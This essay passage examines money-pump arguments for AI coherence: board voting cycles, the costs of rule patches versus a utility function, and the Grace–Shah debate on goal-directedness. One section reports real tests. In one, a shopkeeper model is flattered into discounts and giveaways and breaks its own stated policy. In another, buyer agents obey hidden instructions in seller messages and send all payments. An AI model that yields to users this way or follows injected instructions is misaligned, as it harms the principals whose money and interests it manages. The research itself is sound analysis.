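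Clear everyday cases of money-pumping are hard to find. The person who started the online discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* had been looking for months without success. One reply described an acquaintance who would buy a game console, realize he couldn't pay his rent, sell the console cheaply to friends, and do much the same a few months later. Another reader thought he was just bad at budgeting. Others suggested that people change their behaviour after losing money this way, and pointed to penny auctions, where customers pay for each bid and seem gradually to give up. Anecdotes like these can't settle much, but customers can easily stop their losses completely by leaving an auction site, without changing what they want.

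### Boards that keep voting by majority

Institutions have had more time to respond to their weaknesses than a volunteer has in an hour. Bales observes that companies compete ruthlessly, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when no director's own preferences are cyclic. Suppose three directors rank three suppliers as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
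|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a board of three directors, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y and outvote Carol. Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z and outvote Alice, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X and outvote Bob. If the board has a contract with X, a broker who charges $1,000 per change can propose Z, then Y, then X again, and win every vote. The board ends up back with X and $3,000 less, which all three directors consider worse.

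One common remedy is a fixed agenda. A board with cyclic preferences over three suppliers, for example, votes on two of them, puts the winner against the third, and then stops. The board can no longer keep switching suppliers, but the order of the votes now decides the result.

| First vote | Winner then faces | Result if directors back their favourite each time | Result if they look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
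| X or Y | Z | Z | Y |
| Y or Z | X | X | Z |
| Z or X | Y | Y | X |

In the first row, X beats Y and then loses to Z. Directors who look ahead see that Y would beat Z if it got through the first vote. Bob prefers X to Y, but he votes for Y because it is the best result he can get. The broker has lost a way to collect fees, but whoever sets the agenda can obtain any of the three results in either case, provided they know how the directors will vote. A supplier therefore has a reason to befriend the chair.

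The board could instead forbid members to reopen a settled question. This is the no-buyback rule in another form and has the same defect, because the board would lose $2,000 and end up with Y, which a majority likes less than X. Requiring unanimity would block the pump entirely, since each of the three changes has one opponent, but it would also let a single director block any other change.

Bales makes a similar point about democracies. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z and the next Z to X, so a country can pay to end up back where it started as its governments change. Countries that compete for money and power tolerate this, so Bales infers that the losses are small, that the benefits of voting outweigh them, or both.

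This evidence is only suggestive, as he acknowledges. It would be stronger if he had an example of a board that lost money to a cycle, understood why, and kept majority voting anyway. Cycles may be rare, or agendas may stop most of them before anyone can profit. In that case, the institutions have adopted a rule that limits the damage but kept the procedure that causes it. They also have an obvious reason not to go further. Letting Bob decide everything would give the board a consistent ranking, but Alice and Carol would be unlikely to see that as an improvement.

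### AI shopkeepers and shoppers

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that customers used the office chat system to talk the model into giving them many discount codes, and some persuaded it to lower prices it had already quoted. The model also gave away goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

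The customers took advantage of a model that was too accommodating. This wasn't a money pump in the strict sense, since no cycle of trades was involved. When an employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount even though they made up 99% of its customers, the model replied that this was an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

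So the model could identify the weakness and state a sensible remedy, which covers the third step of Omohundro's argument and the start of the fourth, but the remedy didn't last. A shopkeeper that handles each conversation separately needs a written copy of its new policy that it will check before the next customer asks, much as Thornley's rule needs a record of past refusals.

The developers made the lasting changes. In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, they switched to newer models and added better tools for tracking stock, costs and customers. They also required the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Results improved, but so much changed at once that it is hard to say how much these required checks contributed.

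They also made a second AI agent the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Limiting discounts and giveaways did little to reduce the eagerness to please that had made the shop easy to exploit.

AI shopping agents can also be exploited. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which AI agents buy from other AI agents. The researchers had some sellers invent credentials, exaggerate their popularity, or hide instructions to the buyer in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these tactics. When the dishonest seller used hidden instructions, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models sent it every payment. Buyers also tended to accept the first offer they received, so a seller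 gained far more from replying quickly than from offering better quality.

Andon Labs included dishonest suppliers in *Vending-Bench 2* (2025), a simulation in which a model runs a vending business for a year. It said GPT-5.1 did worse partly because it trusted suppliers too much. In one case, the model paid a supplier before agreeing on an order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Gemini 3 Pro did better, in part because it looked for suppliers with good prices from the start.

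Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence of how easily a current system could be cheated, though they show that models can differ greatly in how well they screen traders. The market simulation compared models and sales tactics but didn't track what buyers changed after losing money. If the next version of a model resists a trick that fooled the last one, that is most likely because its developers trained it differently.

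### Do more capable models have more orderly preferences?

Bales suspects that intelligence may make an agent easier to exploit. Many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility, and an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. The best-known measurements of language models are evidence for the opposite.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. More capable models gave more decisive answers, and the fit was better for them. They also had fewer cycles among three outcomes, with the largest models producing cycles in less than 1% of the triples tested. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of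 answers to the three pairwise questions form a cycle.

That is a large improvement, but it would still leave a trader many cycles to exploit. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million triples, and 1% of those is about 207,000. This count doesn't show how much a trader could extract, because many of the cycles might involve outcomes that the model ranks almost equally, so that it would pay very little for each swap.

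The method also can't reveal preferential gaps. The models had to pick one of two options, and if the answer depended on which option came first, the researchers treated the model as roughly indifferent. An agent with a gap between the options might answer the same way. Only a test that slightly improves one option, like the one for models trained to have gaps, could distinguish a gap from indifference.

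Such answers may not be stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural values models seem to express in surveys vary with the format of the questions. If preferences between outcomes vary in the same way, a model could be consistent within one questionnaire, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's student was when all the questions were choices, and still be exploited by a trader who words each offer differently.

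Even if more capable models do have more coherent preferences, these measurements are not evidence that the models became coherent by noticing losses and repairing themselves. *Utility Engineering* compares separately trained models. A model might be more coherent because it learned from more text or understood the questions better, without anyone having exploited it. This would still support Omohundro's forecast that AI systems will become coherent, but the cause would differ from the one he proposed. Testing his explanation would require a model that has a known preference cycle, loses something it cares about when pumped, and can edit both its preferences and its rules for accepting offers. The people in the arbitrage experiments had similar freedom, and they changed their prices.

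## Patching exploits one at a time or adopting a utility function

The people who lost money to money pumps in laboratory experiments lowered a few prices and left most of their other answers alone. An AI system that found it was losing money could similarly add a rule, or patch, to block each weakness it discovers. Or it could adopt a utility function and remove all the weaknesses at once.

An agent that patches exploits one at a time still loses to exploiters who get past its rules, misses out on good offers that the rules reject, and has to check every offer against them. An agent that adopts a utility function has to build it, compute with it, and give up some of its current preferences, including at least one from every cycle.

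### When patches are cheaper

Suppose an agent with several preference cycles meets 1,000 traders, 20 of them exploiters. Its patches stop 18 of the exploiters, and the other two take $3 each. The patches also make it refuse ten honest offers worth $1 each, and checking the rules costs 1 cent per trader.

If the agent adopted a utility function, nobody could pump it and it would accept every good offer. But working out and testing the function would cost $500, and using it would cost half a cent per trader. The agent would also have dropped preferences such as the one for C over A. Suppose it faces five one-off choices of this kind, and each time it takes an option that it used to value at $1 less than the alternative.

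| Patches | Cost per 1,000 traders | Utility function | Cost per 1,000 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiters who get through | $6 | Computing | $5 |
| Good offers refused | $10 | Choices against old preferences | $5 |
| Checking the rules | $10 | | |
| Total | $26 | Total | $10, plus $500 once |

The utility function saves $16 per 1,000 traders, so it recovers the $500 after 31,250 traders. Higher stakes also make it more worthwhile, because they raise the value of each trade but not the cost of computing.

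| Traders | Value of each trade | Patches | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | As above | $26 | $510 |
| 100,000 | As above | $2,600 | $1,500 |
| 1,000 | 10 times higher | $170 | $555 |
| 1,000 | 100 times higher | $1,610 | $1,005 |

With 1,000 traders, the two repairs cost the same when the stakes are 45 times higher than in the original example.

Even an agent that trades a lot may be better off without a utility function, depending on how often the function would make it choose against its old preferences. If it had to do so 25 times per 1,000 traders instead of five, the utility function would cost $30 per 1,000 traders, even without counting the $500. Patches would then be cheaper for any number of traders, at the original stakes or higher.

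### Bales's case against full immunity

Bales thinks the drawbacks of complete immunity to money pumps probably outweigh the benefits, partly because a weakness does no harm if nobody exploits it. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and be able to supply the goods. If none of the 1,000 traders met all these conditions, the agent in the example would do best to make no repair, unless it was also wasting resources on its own.

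Immunity to money pumps also protects an agent less than it seems to, because an exploiter who can't run a pump can try fraud or threats instead. Suppose that if the agent adopted a utility function, the two exploiters who got past the patches would lie about their goods, and each would succeed half the time and take the same $3. The utility function would then save the agent only $3 of the $6 on average.

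However, effort spent on tidying preferences could have gone into other abilities, such as understanding financial markets. Bales concedes that developers might avoid this tradeoff if they put enough work into a system to improve everything at once.

Computation is a more stubborn problem. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, considers an agent that can receive S different observations and take A different actions at each of N points in time. The straightforward way of finding its best action takes a number of steps proportional to

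N · Sᴺ · Aᴺ.

With ten observations and ten actions, looking ten points ahead takes about 10²¹ steps, and looking twenty ahead takes about 2 × 10⁴¹. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would finish the shorter calculation in 17 minutes and the longer one in about six million billion years.

Omohundro accepts that real systems will therefore only approximate full rationality, coming closer as they get more computing power. Bales adds that an agent can make the calculation manageable by describing the world more coarsely, though it then loses distinctions that might matter.

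Patches save computation mainly for agents that don't plan. A patched agent that looks ahead has to search through the same possible futures as one with a utility function. It may even have more work to do, since an agent that violates independence can't always find its favourite plan by making one choice at a time.

Bales's most original point concerns an AI system that trains its successor. He isn't convinced that AI systems will rewrite themselves, so he considers the whole process of development, in which people, competition between products, and AI systems all shape the next model. Suppose the system doing the training prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it produces a successor that ranks A over B over C. If the successor holds C and $100, it will pay $1 for A. Its maker prefers C to A, so by the maker's standards the successor has paid to become worse off. (Bales assumes that the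 maker cares about what the successor gets, not only about what the maker has itself.)

The loss is real, but whether the maker complains depends on which swaps the trader offers. If a trader sold the successor B in exchange for C, and then A in exchange for B, the maker would approve of both swaps, even though the successor would end up with A and $98, which is worse than the result of the direct swap. A maker with cyclic preferences would object to any ranking it could give its successor. It should also object to a successor that inherits the cycle without any patches, since a trader could lead it around the cycle until its money ran out.

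### Weak pressure and the risk of losing values

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh point out that small losses put little pressure on an agent to change. This applies well to an agent with patches, which in the example loses only $6 to exploiters for every 1,000 traders it meets.

*AI prediction case study 5* also argues that becoming a utility maximizer can endanger the agent's own values. A maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. Suppose an agent likes quiet but has never had to choose between quiet and money, so it forgets to include quiet in its utility function. After adopting that function, the agent would accept any amount of noise for an extra cent. It would also have no reason to correct the mistake, because the function gives quiet no value.

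Even a small chance of this can outweigh the savings. A 1% chance of losing something worth $10,000 costs $100 on average, almost four times the cost of patches for 1,000 traders. Omohundro recognizes the danger and expects a system to study itself and deliberate thoroughly before changing anything. That should reduce the risk, but the study adds to the cost of building the function, and an agent that understands itself poorly may not know what it has missed.

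Armstrong and colleagues think the case for repair is strongest in a competitive environment, where others are likely to exploit any weakness they can. For the sake of group cohesion, agents might agree not to become fully rational, but such an agreement would protect an agent only from those who kept to it.

### Omohundro's case for repair in advance

The argument for fixing every weakness at once starts from a limit on learning through losses. In his November 2007 talk, Omohundro said that evolution fixes only the bugs that are currently being exploited. He thinks this is why people behave quite rationally in situations their ancestors often met but make systematic mistakes in new ones. A few months later, he said the same of economic competition. A self-improving system, by contrast, can examine its own structure and look for every weakness that anyone might exploit in the future.

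An agent that patches weaknesses only after they cause losses has to suffer each kind of loss at least once. If it has 50 undiscovered weaknesses and loses $3 to each before patching it, it loses $150. That is tolerable, but an agent with $100 that loses $99 to the first pump has only $1 left by the time it patches the weakness. Searching for weaknesses in advance is worth more when a single loss could be ruinous.

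An agent that searches for weaknesses in advance could patch them before anyone exploits them, so searching doesn't commit it to a utility function. A utility function would also protect it against money pumps that the search missed. Petersen's rule gives the same kind of guarantee to an agent whose only irregularity is preferential gaps. An agent with cyclic preferences needs something more drastic for such a guarantee, such as refusing every offer or following a plan that covers all offers.

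Omohundro said in the November talk that a system needs few extra resources to represent its preferences as a utility function rather than in some other form, and that doing so rules out circular preferences. He is right about storage, since a utility function for 500 outcomes needs 500 numbers, while a list of preferences between every pair has 124,750 entries. But the agent still has to decide what the numbers should be, and if it has 50 separate cycles, it has to decide 50 times which preference to give up.

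He also argues for clear goals without relying on money pumps. A system that expects its later versions to modify themselves needs to tell them what it wants. Otherwise a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, might turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them. This is a good reason to write preferences down, but it doesn't show that they should form a utility function, since an agent can state explicitly that it has no preference between A and B.

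### Gaps between patches and rules that conflict

Adversaries make patching harder because they have a reason to look for exploits the patches miss. Suppose an agent with the usual preference cycle looks ahead and refuses to buy back anything it has given up. The Upfront Money Pump still works on this agent, because the agent pays to keep A, which it has never given up.

Adding a rule against paying for what the agent already has doesn't help, because the agent then swaps A for B. With a further rule against accepting anything it likes less than its current holding, the agent would refuse B and take C for free. But a trader who repeats rejected offers could still leave the agent with B and $98 despite all three rules. The last rule would also stop the agent from swapping A for something worse that it could then exchange for something better than A.

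If exploiters discover a gap like this and tell each other, all 20 in the original example might get through instead of two. The patches would then cost $80 per 1,000 traders, and the utility function would make up for its $500 cost after about 7,100 traders instead of 31,250.

Patches can also conflict with each other. Suppose an agent prefers flat A to flat B, and has moved from A to flat C. The lease on C runs out, and only A and B are available. One rule forbids the agent from taking back anything it has given up, which excludes A. Another forbids it from taking anything it likes less than something it has given up, which excludes B. The agent has to break a rule or go without a flat.

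Ranking the rules by priority resolves the conflict, but either ranking has a drawback. If the ban on taking things back has priority, the agent moves to B, which it likes less than A. If the ban on worse options has priority, it moves back to A, and that sort of move lets a money pump start again. Its developers could allow it to take something back only when it can't keep what it has, but that adds another rule and gives a trader a reason to offer short leases.

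The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and 100 rules form 4,950. If ten rules cost 1 cent per trader to check and the cost rises in proportion to the number of rules, 100 rules cost 10 cents per trader, and a utility function recoups its $500 cost after about 4,700 traders. An agent can slow this growth by replacing several narrow rules with one general rule. Petersen's theorem makes this possible for preferential gaps.

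Developers may prefer a single scale for reasons unrelated to traders. In 2013, Omohundro gave the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli missile-defence system. Each interception used two $50,000 missiles, while many of the incoming rockets cost a few hundred dollars and were likely to land harmlessly. The system therefore had to weigh the expected harm from a rocket against the cost of stopping it.

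Suppose such a system fires two missiles, costing $100,000 in total, to prevent $60,000 of expected harm in one town, but lets through a rocket that will do $150,000 of expected harm in another. Using the two missiles there instead would prevent $90,000 more harm at no extra cost. Any fixed rate of exchange between missiles and damage would avoid this mistake, but a long list of special rules might not. Omohundro expects designers of important systems to make them consistent, so a system like this could have a utility function from the beginning.

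### Is a patched agent already a utility maximizer?

A utility function can also replace the rules. Hibbard (2014) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that utility functions can express the preferences that rules define and settle what to do when the rules conflict. For example, an agent might subtract 5 points for taking back a flat it had given up and 8 for taking a flat it likes less than one it had given up. With these penalties, the agent moves to A when the lease on C ends.

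The patched agent now maximizes a utility function, but this seems to give Omohundro little support. The penalties depend on which flats the agent had before, so the function ranks whole histories and not just what the agent ends up with. Any agent maximizes some utility function over histories, such as one that gives 1 point to the history in which the agent does exactly what it actually does and 0 to every other.

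Bales illustrates this with someone who starts with an apple and pays a penny for each of three swaps, first to a banana, then to a carrot, then back to an apple. Perhaps the person most wants a banana at the first swap, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Each penny would then buy something they wanted, even though the swaps seem to be a plain case of cyclic preferences.

We can test whether saying that an agent has a utility function predicts anything by counting the behaviour it rules out. Suppose an agent chooses once between every pair of ten options. There are 45 pairs, so there are about 35 trillion possible patterns of choices. If the agent has a utility function over the ten options and no ties, its choices must follow one of about 3.6 million rankings, so only about one pattern in ten million fits. But each of the 35 trillion patterns fits some utility function over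 histories, so saying that the agent has one of those predicts nothing about its choices.

Describing an agent as a utility maximizer is useful only if we limit what the utility function can depend on. Bales suggests that we might find such limits by studying how developers train AI systems, or by arguing that successful agents will tend to have simple goals. Armstrong and colleagues similarly think that general claims about utility maximizers hold only for those with fairly simple goals. Bales adds that, once we know this much about a system's goals, we may learn more from the goals than from the mathematics.

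By this test, the agent with the two penalties counts as a utility maximizer, though in a weak sense. Its utility function is short, and we can use it to predict how the agent will treat flats it has never seen. But these predictions come from the rules, and they differ from what Omohundro's argument would lead us to expect. Two agents with the same flat, money and offer may choose differently because one of them used to live in A.

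### Shah's argument and Grace's reply

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has used the point about histories against a wider set of claims about AI risk. The disagreement concerns whether coherence, in the sense of having preferences that fit expected utility theory, makes a system "goal-directed". That means, roughly, behaving in ways that look aimed at an outcome, such as accumulating resources and acting similarly in different situations. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out his argument in this way:

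1. Any behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected utility. Even a creature that only twitches on the ground might have a utility function that gives 1 to those exact twitches and 0 to everything else.
2. So knowing that a system maximizes expected utility tells us nothing about how it will behave.
3. In particular, it doesn't tell us that the system will be goal-directed.
4. Not all behaviour is dangerous, so coherence alone can't show that an AI system will be dangerous.

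Grace agrees that a coherent system could in principle behave in any way. But she thinks the second step doesn't follow from the first, because a consideration can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Coherence also concerns how a system's behaviour fits its actual preferences and beliefs. An observer might invent a utility function under which the twitching is coherent, but if the creature wants something else and can change itself, it has a reason to stop.

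Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for access that seems no better than what it had for $5. If it likes saying yes to salespeople, it has made no mistake. But if it wants a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently in different comparisons, it is wasting $1 a week by its own standards.

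This answers Shah if his argument is about what AI systems are likely to do. But Grace allows that he may have meant only that coherence doesn't logically guarantee goal-directed behaviour, in which case this doesn't answer him and they can both be right.

Grace's reply helps Omohundro less than it might seem to. She says the natural way for the assistant to change its behaviour is to change its preferences, but it could instead adopt a rule to compare each new deal with every earlier one before accepting. That would save the $1 a week and leave the inconsistent weights in place. The pressure she describes is against waste, which an agent can often reduce with a patch.

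She has a better argument about where a system will end up if it does change its preferences. Suppose it will accept any value from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball. It will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is much less likely to develop a desire for one particular sequence of red and blue balls, though that would be coherent too. The repaired system will therefore resemble the old one but pursue its existing goals more effectively, because it will waste less effort working against itself.

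Grace doesn't know how strong the force toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and many still have the Allais preferences. She points out that the force's strength depends on how difficult change is, and change may be much easier for a program that can edit itself than for a species.

### Which premises the rules weaken

Omohundro's argument works only if an agent's preferences create a weakness, the weakness does damage, and the agent notices it and repairs itself so that it behaves like a utility maximizer. The choice rules weaken different parts of this argument.

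| Rule | Premise it weakens | Where the premise still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing every trade | The weakness will do damage | The agent loses good bargains, which is another reason to change |
| Never going back to a worse option | Preferential gaps are a weakness | The agent has cyclic preferences or loses its record |
| Looking ahead | The weakness will do damage | The trader repeats offers or charges at the outset |
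| Sticking to a plan | The weakness will do damage | Offers arrive that the plan doesn't cover |
| Choosing whom to trade with | Adversaries will exploit the weakness | The agent wastes resources on its own |

None of the rules weakens the premise that the agent will notice it can be exploited. An agent has to notice this before it can adopt a rule by itself, though a developer can install a rule in an agent that never notices.

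The rules most weaken the premise that the agent will repair its preferences, because each gives it a cheaper way to cut its losses. Some incentive to repair them remains. In the original example, an agent with no patches would lose $60 to the 20 exploiters, and it would recover the cost of adopting a utility function after meeting 10,000 traders. With patches, that takes 31,250 traders. An agent that expects to meet a million traders should still adopt the utility function, while one that expects to meet 20,000 should now keep its patches.

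The premise therefore survives as a claim about probability. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists roughly what has to be true before an agent will make its preferences coherent without outside help:

- It can detect the flaw, which may be hard if the flaw lies in how a great many preferences fit together.
- It has a realistic chance of losing enough to make the problem a priority.
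- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent. It might instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since each of the trades was good.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

If each of the four conditions independently had a 70% chance of being true, there would be only a 24% chance that all were true. Patches make the second condition less likely, so they lower this figure.

But an agent can also become coherent without repairing itself. Grace mentions that its makers may have reason to make it more coherent, and that coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. If self-repair and these two routes each had an independent 24% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 56%. The figures are only illustrative, and the routes aren't independent, since a patch that satisfies the agent may satisfy its makers too.

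Makers may have a reason to intervene even when their system is coherent. In one of Grace's examples, an AI system values red balls more on Tuesdays. It buys one for $15 after its owner refused to pay $13. The system's own preferences don't conflict, but it and its owner together could have done better, so the owner has a reason to change it.

Bales's weaker version of the prediction that the repaired agent will behave like a utility maximizer also holds. In this version, the agent is pushed toward approximating a utility maximizer in situations where exploitation is likely. A patched agent fits this description, since its rules cover the exploits that it or its developers thought likely, and it still acts on its original preferences elsewhere.
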